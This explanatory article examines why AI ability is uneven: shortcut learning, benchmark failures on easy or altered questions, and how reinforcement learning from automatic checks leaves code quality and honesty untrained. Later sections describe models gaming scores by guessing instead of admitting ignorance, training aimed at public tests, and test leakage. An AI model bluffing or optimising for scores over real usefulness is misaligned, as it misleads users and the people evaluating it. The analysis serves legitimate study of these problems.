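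TASTE fits Todd's argument less well. If models were gaining this kind of taste as quickly as they gain programming skill, the newest ones should stand out, but most of them still do not score clearly better than guessing. However, the uncertainty of 10 points in each direction could hide a moderate improvement, and Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. A larger set of pairs would help resolve this. Maintainers' reviews of patches are also inconclusive. METR estimated that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

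Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as well. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools. A program can score those problems too, so being easy to check was not enough for progress to speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up, but it had too little early data to be confident that progress had not sped up.

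Any list of tasks on which AI is improving is also biased, because it can include only tasks that someone has found a way to score. Nobody has a three-year graph of how well models choose research programmes, for example. Todd replies that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on tasks with slow feedback but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. The second point is a significant concession, since training that takes longer would normally mean slower progress. The third needs to be tested with controlled experiments. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

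There is still disagreement about how much slower. Todd thinks existing trends would make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks within about four years, and that more efficient learning algorithms could bring this forward. Since finding such an algorithm is probably a verifiable task, Todd suggests it could happen in as little as a year. A program can test whether a new algorithm learns faster than an old one, but a serious test of a training method can take days on expensive hardware. NVIDIA's system could try up to 1,800 programs per problem at the informatics olympiad because each took seconds to run. When a laboratory can test fewer ideas, its progress depends more on choosing the right ones.

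## Errors on easy questions and on small changes to familiar ones

Frontier models still get some easy questions wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Experts may disagree about which research proposal is better, but these questions have clear answers, so researchers can repeat one, change one detail at a time and narrow down the cause of an error. Many people suspect that the model has learned a rule that worked on its training data for the wrong reason.

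### Rules that work for the wrong reason

Suppose a model learns arithmetic from school word problems, and the word "altogether" appears in every addition problem and nowhere else. The model could learn to work out the situation described, or to add the numbers whenever "altogether" appears. Both rules make no errors in training, so they have the same training loss. Then a user writes that Ana has 12 apples altogether, of which 5 are green, and asks how many are not green. Working out the situation gives 7, but adding the numbers gives 17. If half of the users' problems are like this one, the keyword rule's error rate rises from 0% in training to 50% in use.

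Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the right answer $y$ that the core part lacks, and in use it carries none. With $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the cases met in use,

$$z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ under }P,\qquad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ under }Q.$$

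A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. This definition is a little too narrow for arithmetic, where the core part determines the answer and the keyword adds nothing. A network may still learn the keyword because it is easier to pick up. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that people, like networks, tend to learn rules that are too simple for the data, and that both do better when simple rules come before the exceptions.

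Models can take shortcuts even when they write out their reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on artificial arithmetic problems in which certain values of one number, such as 0 or 2, went with particular answers. The models skipped steps more often when one of those values appeared. A model's confidence also does not show whether it has used a shortcut or a sound rule. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that accidental associations in training text cause errors that models, including larger ones, repeat consistently and with high confidence.

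### A model that can solve only hard puzzles

Outsiders find it hard to catch a frontier model using a shortcut because they don't know what was in its training data. *Let’s teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) therefore argues for studying generalisation with games, where researchers can control how hard the problems are and check the answers. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, went further and trained a small model from scratch only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

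Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: the fifteen tile numbers, a blank and a full stop. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board. Each symbol after that names the tile that slides into the blank space, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards. The model, a network of the type behind ChatGPT, then learned to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. To play, it receives the 16 symbols of a new board and writes the rest.

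The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards it had never seen. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it made exactly the moves the teacher would have made, and in two of the other four it solved the board by a different route. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training data covered a tiny fraction of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. On a board that was already solved, it only had to write a full stop, but it again made a few moves and lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

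Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there was roughly a 70% chance that the million training boards included none. Testing on random boards was also very unlikely to expose the problem, since the chance of finding such a board among 3,000 is about 0.1%.

The rarity of easy boards does not fully explain the model's errors. Every one of the teacher's solutions ends with a board one move from finished, followed by the last move and the full stop. The model had therefore practised finishing the puzzle about a million times, but always at the end of a long sentence. The right move depends only on the current arrangement of tiles, but the model's moves evidently depended on something else as well. It may have learned that the opening of a sentence is always followed by a long series of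 moves, which was true in training but has nothing to do with the puzzle. Bhatia's results do not establish which rule it learned.

Bhatia notes that people fail in the opposite way, since a person who can solve a scrambled board can solve an easy one. Adding easy starting boards to the training data would probably fix the fault, but somebody would first have to think of testing one. The demonstration proves that a network can combine near-perfect scores with absurd failures, but frontier models may fail for other reasons, because they learn from far more varied data and can reason in words before they answer.

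### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, looked for absurd failures in 18 current models. Their benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions, 316 of them with an image. The questions ask a model to count objects, follow an arrow, sort a list or notice that an event never happened. They come in families of four, an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but leave the task the same. One family shows coloured lettering and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word, the third letter, every vowel or the second consonant, depending on the version. The models answered each question six times, without tools.

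The main score is strict because a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or sixteen correct answers in all. Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance of this from the six runs with the usual formula for pass^k (success in all k attempts). Under that formula, one wrong answer in six cuts a question's score to one third.

| Model | One attempt | All 4 attempts at a question | All 16 in a family |
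|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models average 97% on a single attempt and 85.8% on whole families. A family requires sixteen correct answers, so if each attempt carried an independent 3% risk of error, the models would get only about 61% of families right ($0.97^{16}\approx0.61$). Their errors must therefore be concentrated in relatively few families.

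On average, the five best models get all four attempts at a question right 95.5% of the time (middle column). If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, the models would complete $0.955^4\approx83\%$ of families, which is close to the actual 85.8%. Most of the concentration of errors therefore comes from individual questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong, and failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family.

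GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four attempts is 97.9%, barely higher than its score on a single attempt, so retrying hardly ever helps. It answers nearly all the questions correctly every time and gets about a dozen wrong nearly every time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely lack the underlying ability, since in almost every family at least one of the sixteen attempts succeeds. This standard is generous, because a model would meet it even if it always solved three of a family's four questions and never solved the fourth. The researchers estimate that about half of the shortfall across all the models comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. If the four questions really are the same task, such a failure is a good example of sensitivity to small changes.

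However, a change that seems small to a person may be large for a model. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. The models that failed it came from three companies, so the cause is unlikely to be the quirks of individual models. The variant probably contains something that is hard for all of them. A user who asks a second model to check the first may therefore get the same wrong answer twice.

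Error rates on Humanity's First Exam overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had got wrong. They also had four people answer each original question using only pen and paper or a plain text file. Individual answers were right 90.8% of the time, even though the final set includes only questions that at least three of the four people had solved. The best models are therefore more accurate than an unaided person, even on questions chosen because a model had got them wrong.

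The mistakes remain surprising because people and models find different questions hard. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and best on images, and models did the reverse. Across 19 question types, the rank correlation between people's and models' accuracy was −0.64. Models almost always got logical deduction right, although it was the hardest type for people.

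About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the models tested, classified the errors, and Gemini 4 Carbon's classifications matched in 84% of cases. Further reasoning helps little with visual errors. Reasoning at length instead of briefly raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A model can recheck its spelling of a word letter by letter, but rechecking its list of the mugs in an image won't reveal one it failed to detect.

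Even so, models are improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on whole families and its successor scored 73.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%. None of these four models was on the panel used to select the questions.

### Altered school problems

Researchers have for years tested models on altered versions of familiar problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known of these tests, *GSM-Symbolic*, in 2024. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, made them into templates, and filled in new names and numbers. Many models' scores varied from one version to the next, and fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names did.

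Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem reduced accuracy far more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems seldom include a number that the solution doesn't need, so the shortcut of using every number works on nearly all of them.

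The results were weaker evidence against the best models of the day, whose accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues also did not test people, and some people would surely have made the same mistake of subtracting the kiwis.

Current models make these mistakes less often. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Since the best models get only about 3% of all answers wrong, such mistakes are now rare even on questions designed to provoke them. Results on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday and trick questions, also suggest improvement. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and its website used to state that they outscored every model, including a Claude Fable model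 at 81.9%, but that statement is now crossed out.

### Longer problems and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Other researchers kept the rules of a problem the same but made it longer. *Faith and Fate*, an early example from Ai2, tested GPT-4 on multiplying two three-digit numbers. The model's accuracy rose from 59% to 92% when the prompt included worked steps, but stayed near zero on much harder problems. Models trained heavily on such tasks did very well on problems like those in their training data but failed outside that range.

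In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the idea to models that reason at length before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* used four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, and the models had to write them all out for a program to check. According to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Are Getting Stumped by a Simple Children's Game*, accuracy was below 80% with seven discs and close to zero with eight.

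Critics found serious faults in the scoring. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen pointed out that solutions for the tallest towers needed more text than the models could write, and that some models cut their answers short for that reason. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one that worked.

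But the limit on text cannot explain a failure at eight discs. Eight discs take 255 moves, or a few thousand tokens, and the models could write tens of thousands. Occasional slips don't explain it well either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if each move carried the same small risk of error, the success rate would be roughly squared, falling from just under 80% to about 60%. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiment and found that models still had trouble at around eight discs but could handle river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed. The original paper was therefore wrong about river crossings but at least partly right about the disc puzzle.

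Listing 255 moves without a mistake tests careful bookkeeping over many steps, while writing a program to generate them tests whether the model knows the method. A person would probably make a mistake in the list too. In practical work, a model that can run code would normally write the program.

A problem can also be hard because many factors interact, even if it is short. The Kempner Institute's *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* reports that models, including the most advanced, do well when they have to weigh a few factors and much worse when many interact. For example, seating eight guests who each refuse to sit beside two of the others is a shorter problem than adding up forty prices, but every seating choice restricts the rest, while each step of the addition needs only the running total.

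The best models of 2026 can manage long problems in which the rules change. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words to rewrite the rules. The models had commands for undoing moves and for listing what each move had changed, so they could recover from a mistake, whereas one mistake would have ruined an attempt in Apple's test. This result comes from a company blog and concerns a different puzzle, but it is hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan many steps ahead.

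### Whether written reasoning only imitates the training data

A second dispute in 2025 concerned chain-of-thought, the steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Together they turn ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN. The models were nearly perfect on the kinds of problem they had practised. On new combinations of operations or strings of a different length, they often wrote plausible steps that led to wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

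As with Bhatia's puzzle, an advantage of this experiment is that the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. It also has the same drawback, because a tiny network that has only read strings of letters may reveal little about a model trained on much of the internet. The failures might also be due more to the choice of training examples than to the type of network. Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small models to tell whether one point in a set of linked points can be reached from another, and found that the models could learn to search when the training distribution was right.

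The proofs of open problems in 2026 show that written reasoning can do more than repeat known solutions. They are compatible with a narrower claim, that models reason less reliably the less a problem resembles those they have practised. This is probably true of people as well.

### Tests designed for people

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who wrote the Yale Review essay on jagged intelligence, thinks the usual way of testing models is at fault. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends testing it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals.

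An exam designed for people relies on facts about how people pass it. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam, which predicts whether a student will be a competent lawyer because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. A model may pass in some other way, and then its score does not support the same prediction.

Mitchell uses the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary tale. In the early 1900s, Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse succeeded only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer, because people relaxed slightly when it reached the right number of taps. Giving the horse more sums would not have exposed this shortcut. Pfungst had to vary what the questioner knew, which is irrelevant to arithmetic. Bhatia's easy board and Apple's kiwi question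 are tests of the same kind.

Defenders of the models reply that people fail on altered problems too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know that the story is about Noah. In the trials for Humanity's First Exam, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. The defenders argue that since such mistakes do not prove that people cannot reason, they do not prove it about models either.

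That reply is a good answer to anyone who infers from a few silly mistakes that models understand nothing, but it does not address Mitchell's point about prediction. Employers and teachers know people's usual errors well enough to allow for them, whereas nobody would have guessed that a model could solve a scrambled puzzle but fail when given one that was already solved. A fair comparison would also give people the same variants as the models, but Kelly and colleagues gave people only the original questions.

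### Telling the causes apart

A model may get an easy question wrong because of chance, weak perception or poor generalisation. Repeating or altering the question helps to tell these causes apart.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question unchanged | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Chance |
| Describe the picture in words | Wrong with the picture, right with the description | Weak perception |
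| Change an irrelevant detail | Always right before, always wrong after | Poor generalisation |

Chance accounts for roughly half of the shortfall in family scores on Humanity's First Exam, but for much less of the best model's shortfall. Weak perception is the most likely cause of most of the remaining errors. A model that miscounts overlapping keys in every picture, including pictures like those it trained on, lacks a skill. Its error rate is already high on familiar pictures and need not rise when the pictures change.

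Some visual errors may still come from shortcuts. Shop photographs usually show clocks set to about ten past ten, so a model could learn to give that time without reading the hands. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 similar misleading associations and found that 15 models which accept images often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped models resist associations they had not met before but lowered their overall performance. Kelly and colleagues did not repeat their picture questions in words, so nobody knows how many of the errors they counted as perception errors came from shortcuts.

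Code is text, so errors in reading pictures cannot explain why maintainers reject a patch. The best models also seldom fail easy questions about text. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, completed 98.3% of the families on mathematics and symbols. The altered riddles are more relevant to practical judgement, because a request at work often looks like a common one except for a single unusual condition. A model that answers the common version may produce code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

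## What rewards from automatic checking leave untrained

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), code that passes its tests usually earns full marks, even if no maintainer would accept it. This fault comes from how developers score the answers, unlike shortcuts, which come from the examples a model trains on. A model could practise on a perfect range of problems and still learn nothing about good design if no part of its score depended on it.

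### How a score becomes a training signal

GRPO, the algorithm in which a model attempts each problem several times, stands for group relative policy optimisation. It first appeared in DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek-R1 later used the approach on a larger scale, according to *OR Else* (2026). Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, which is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula that turns these rewards into advantages:

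$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Take the library website whose login page ignored `normalise_email`, and suppose a model makes four attempts at the fix. The first is the one-line patch that calls the existing function. The second is the seven-line patch that searches the whole membership list. The third converts addresses to capitals, so nobody can log in, and the fourth contains a syntax error. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 0.87 instead of 1.)

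Leaving aside some safeguards against large steps, training then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

which makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The clean patch and the ugly one get the same advantage. The useless check for an empty address gets +1 too, because it was part of an attempt that passed. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever described this as using one final score to train every action that led to it.

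Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. These would speed up learning on long tasks. But they predict the final score, so they would not teach the model to prefer a short patch to a longer one that scores the same.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on problems where nearly all attempts get the same result. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. On a hard problem, training therefore reinforces all the habits in a single messy success almost four times as strongly as in the example above. Developers can drop the division, but that gives less weight to rare successes, which may be the most worth learning from. GRPO can also favour longer answers for reasons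 unrelated to the reward, a bias that a variant called Dr. GRPO tries to correct.

### Qualities that do not affect the reward

The RLVR objective usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$. For a single prompt $x$, the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

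Suppose that 10% of a model's patches are clean and pass the tests, 30% are ugly and pass, and 60% fail. Even if this ideal training eliminated every failure, 25% of the patches would be clean and 75% ugly. Users would see an improvement, because the share of clean, working patches would rise from 10% to 25%. But only one in four working patches would be clean, the same as before training.

The same reasoning applies to any quality $q(y)$ that someone can put on a numerical scale. As training gives the reward more weight, which means raising $1/\beta$, the average quality changes at the rate

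$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Cov}(q,r).$$

The covariance is positive if answers that are better by this standard tend to earn more reward, zero if the two are uncorrelated, and negative if better answers tend to earn less. A quality that does not affect the reward therefore improves only to the extent that it is correlated with something that does.

The correlation between clean code and passing tests can be negative. If half of the failing patches in the example were clean, 40% of all patches would be clean before training and only 25% afterwards, because ugly patches passed more often. This could happen if bloated code that handles every imaginable input passes more hidden tests. In a large program the correlation may well be positive, since tangled code is harder to get right.

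These formulas assume that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. A real network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so a preference for short code could spread from a task that rewards it to one that does not. Real training also uses small groups of attempts, so whichever style happens to pass early on can displace the other.

The Senior SWE-Bench results partly fit the prediction. Larger Claude models solved more tasks, but the share of their working solutions that were tasteful hardly changed. That share more than doubled, however, between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Rewarding models for passing more tests is unlikely to cause such an increase, so OpenAI probably changed something else, such as its example answers or what it rewarded.

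### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Right-or-wrong scoring discourages some good habits, such as admitting ignorance. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect $p$ points, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing is better however small $p$ is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point. Kalai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under such scoring, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

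GRPO turns this into a training signal. Suppose four attempts at a question produce one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training discourages the honest answer as much as the wrong ones.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from answering is

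$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.) With a penalty of 1, the four attempts above would get advantages of +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and, for "I don't know", +0.30.

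Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. They also want this scoring in the main benchmarks, since a few separate tests of honesty would have little influence by comparison. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". Right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification, which is how a good programmer would have responded to the accounts department's vague question about a 40-euro discrepancy.

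OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

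Later results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rate includes sincere mistakes as well as guesses, so it only approximately measures bluffing.

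In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Leading models thus ranged from almost always holding back to answering wrongly more than half the time.

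A model with a high hallucination rate can still be better overall, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, even though its accuracy and net score imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. The last column shows roughly what the models would score if each error subtracted nine points.

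| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 | −29 |

The ranking reverses under a harsher penalty, so the best of the three models for a pub quiz may be the worst for checking drug doses. This assumes that the harsher penalty wouldn't change how the models behave. If the instructions asked for 90% confidence, Claude Fable 5.2 might decline to answer much more often.

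Differences this large between similarly capable models suggest that guessing depends more on how developers train a model than on how much it can learn. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of only 8%, which supports OpenAI's point that a model does not need to be very capable to recognise what it doesn't know. But developers do not publish their reward rules, so outsiders cannot trace a model's rate to a particular penalty.

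### Practice chosen with the tests in mind

Developers also decide which tasks to reward. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams that build new training environments. These teams want the next model to look good at its release, so they look for training that would help with the tests that will appear in the announcement. Sutskever thinks this happens inadvertently. Patel replied that researchers who focus too much on tests are the real reward hackers, meaning that they score well without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

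If this is right, the practice problems become more like the public tests without becoming more like users' work. Test scores then rise faster than usefulness, even if the model gets no worse at anything. Sutskever thought that this effect, combined with poor generalisation, could explain much of the gap. Both parts are needed, because a model that generalised well would apply the skills it practised for tests to other work.

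The evidence is mostly indirect, since developers do not publish lists of their environments. The evidence is better for a cruder problem, the leakage of test questions into training data. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified mainly because of leakage, but also because of faulty tests. It reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

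The two faults make each other worse. A model could fail many of the faulty problems despite solving them properly, but it would pass them if it remembered the accepted patches. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but a higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memory.

Evaluators can look for leakage by comparing models' scores on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on AA-Omniscience and found no sign of leakage, as the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The test was probably weak, because models may have had no chance to train on those public questions, which had replaced the earlier ones in the new version of the benchmark (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

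In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave greater weight in its main index of model ability to tests with private questions or answers, "to prevent gaming". By October, such tests made up 60% of the index. Secrecy prevents leakage but does little about the selection Sutskever described. The firm says publicly that one private test, AA-Briefcase, consists of office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files, and that graders assess analysis and presentation. A developer can use that description to build similar practice projects without seeing the questions.

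Uneven progress is more relevant evidence. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the firm's general index but lost 14 on a test of questions about code, because it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. Similarly, progress has not accelerated on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both results fit Sutskever's account but could have other causes, such as a change in the length of a model's answers.

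Andrej Karpathy made a related argument in late 2025. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs tasks that a model can restart, attempt many times efficiently and have scored automatically, so ability rises quickly around such tasks and lags elsewhere. Benchmarks have these features almost by definition, so developers can easily train on tasks close to them. On this view, we should expect RLVR to produce uneven ability, and benchmarks mostly test the areas where models are strongest.

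The contest results fit Karpathy's argument well. But OpenAI's agents did badly at inference code even though it is easy to check, and models have steadily improved at scoring philosophical arguments, which is hard to check. Automatic checking evidently makes rapid progress easier, but it does not guarantee it and may not be necessary for it.

If developers do train with prominent tests in mind, better tests should lead to better training. FrontierCode 2.0 now makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' index, which gives companies a reason to build training environments that reward mergeable code. Their models' FrontierCode scores may then rise because the models have acquired taste, or because they have learned what the graders look for.

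### Rubrics scored by a model

The most direct remedy is to add the missing quality to the reward. A developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and a second language model scores each answer against it. For the login fault, the rubric might deduct half a point for duplicating an existing function. The four patches would then score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, giving advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training would reinforce the clean patch more strongly than the one that duplicates the function.

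The ugly patch still gets mild encouragement in this example, but raising the deduction to 0.8 would give it an advantage of −0.24, and the model would learn to avoid code that works. If a strong model's other attempts were all clean, even a small deduction would discourage the ugly patch, because GRPO compares attempts only with one another.

A rubric can also fail to check for fabrication. Harvey LAB, the benchmark of legal work, scores documents against detailed criteria, and its latest version on Artificial Analysis also checks them against the source files. A document that would get full marks on the criteria alone gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

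The scoring model can also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders sometimes accept a wrong answer stated with confidence. On WildBench, the only one of their ten benchmarks that gave some credit for uncertainty, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact. In a test, a grader's mistake affects one score. It does more harm in training, because the model makes many attempts and GRPO reinforces any that the grader wrongly rewards.

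Good rubrics also take a long time to write. A FrontierCode task takes 40 hours to prepare. At that rate, preparing as many tasks as NVIDIA used in reinforcement learning for contests would take about 114,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. Developers can have a model write the rubrics instead, but the criteria will then reflect the model's taste, which may be what the developers were trying to improve.

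### Reward models

A reward model learns from people's choices, so nobody has to put the criteria into words. This makes it suitable for training taste, which experts often find easier to recognise than to define.

The method is limited by the accuracy of the reward model's predictions. Suppose its score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, and that the errors vary as much as the true quality does. If the model writes 16 answers and picks the one with the highest score, that answer will on average appear to be about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above. The other half of the apparent improvement is error, because choosing the highest score also favours answers whose errors raised their scores.

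Random errors in a reward model would largely cancel out over a long training run, but systematic ones would not. If the people who chose between answers tended to prefer confident explanations, the reward model will score those explanations higher, and confidence will correlate with reward whether or not it is justified. The covariance formula then predicts that training will make answers more confident. Disagreement among experts also limits what a reward model can learn from their judgements. A reward model trained on the safety researchers' first impressions in the TASTE study, for example, would learn mostly noise and individual quirks.

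### Rewards without a verifier

Some answers are easy for a person to check but hard for a simple program. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No". During training, a model answered it 16 times in 10 different wordings, such as "No, quantum physics is not deterministic". All 16 answers meant the same thing, but a program that looks for an exact match would reward only "No".

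Their method, Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), uses the model being trained in place of a verifier. The model writes $M$ solutions $s_1,\dots,s_M$ to a question $q$. The reward for an answer $a$, given the reference answer $a^*$, is

$$R(a,a^*)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_j,q)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s_j,q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_j,q)}.$$

An answer scores highly if the lines of reasoning that lead to it also tend to lead to the reference answer.

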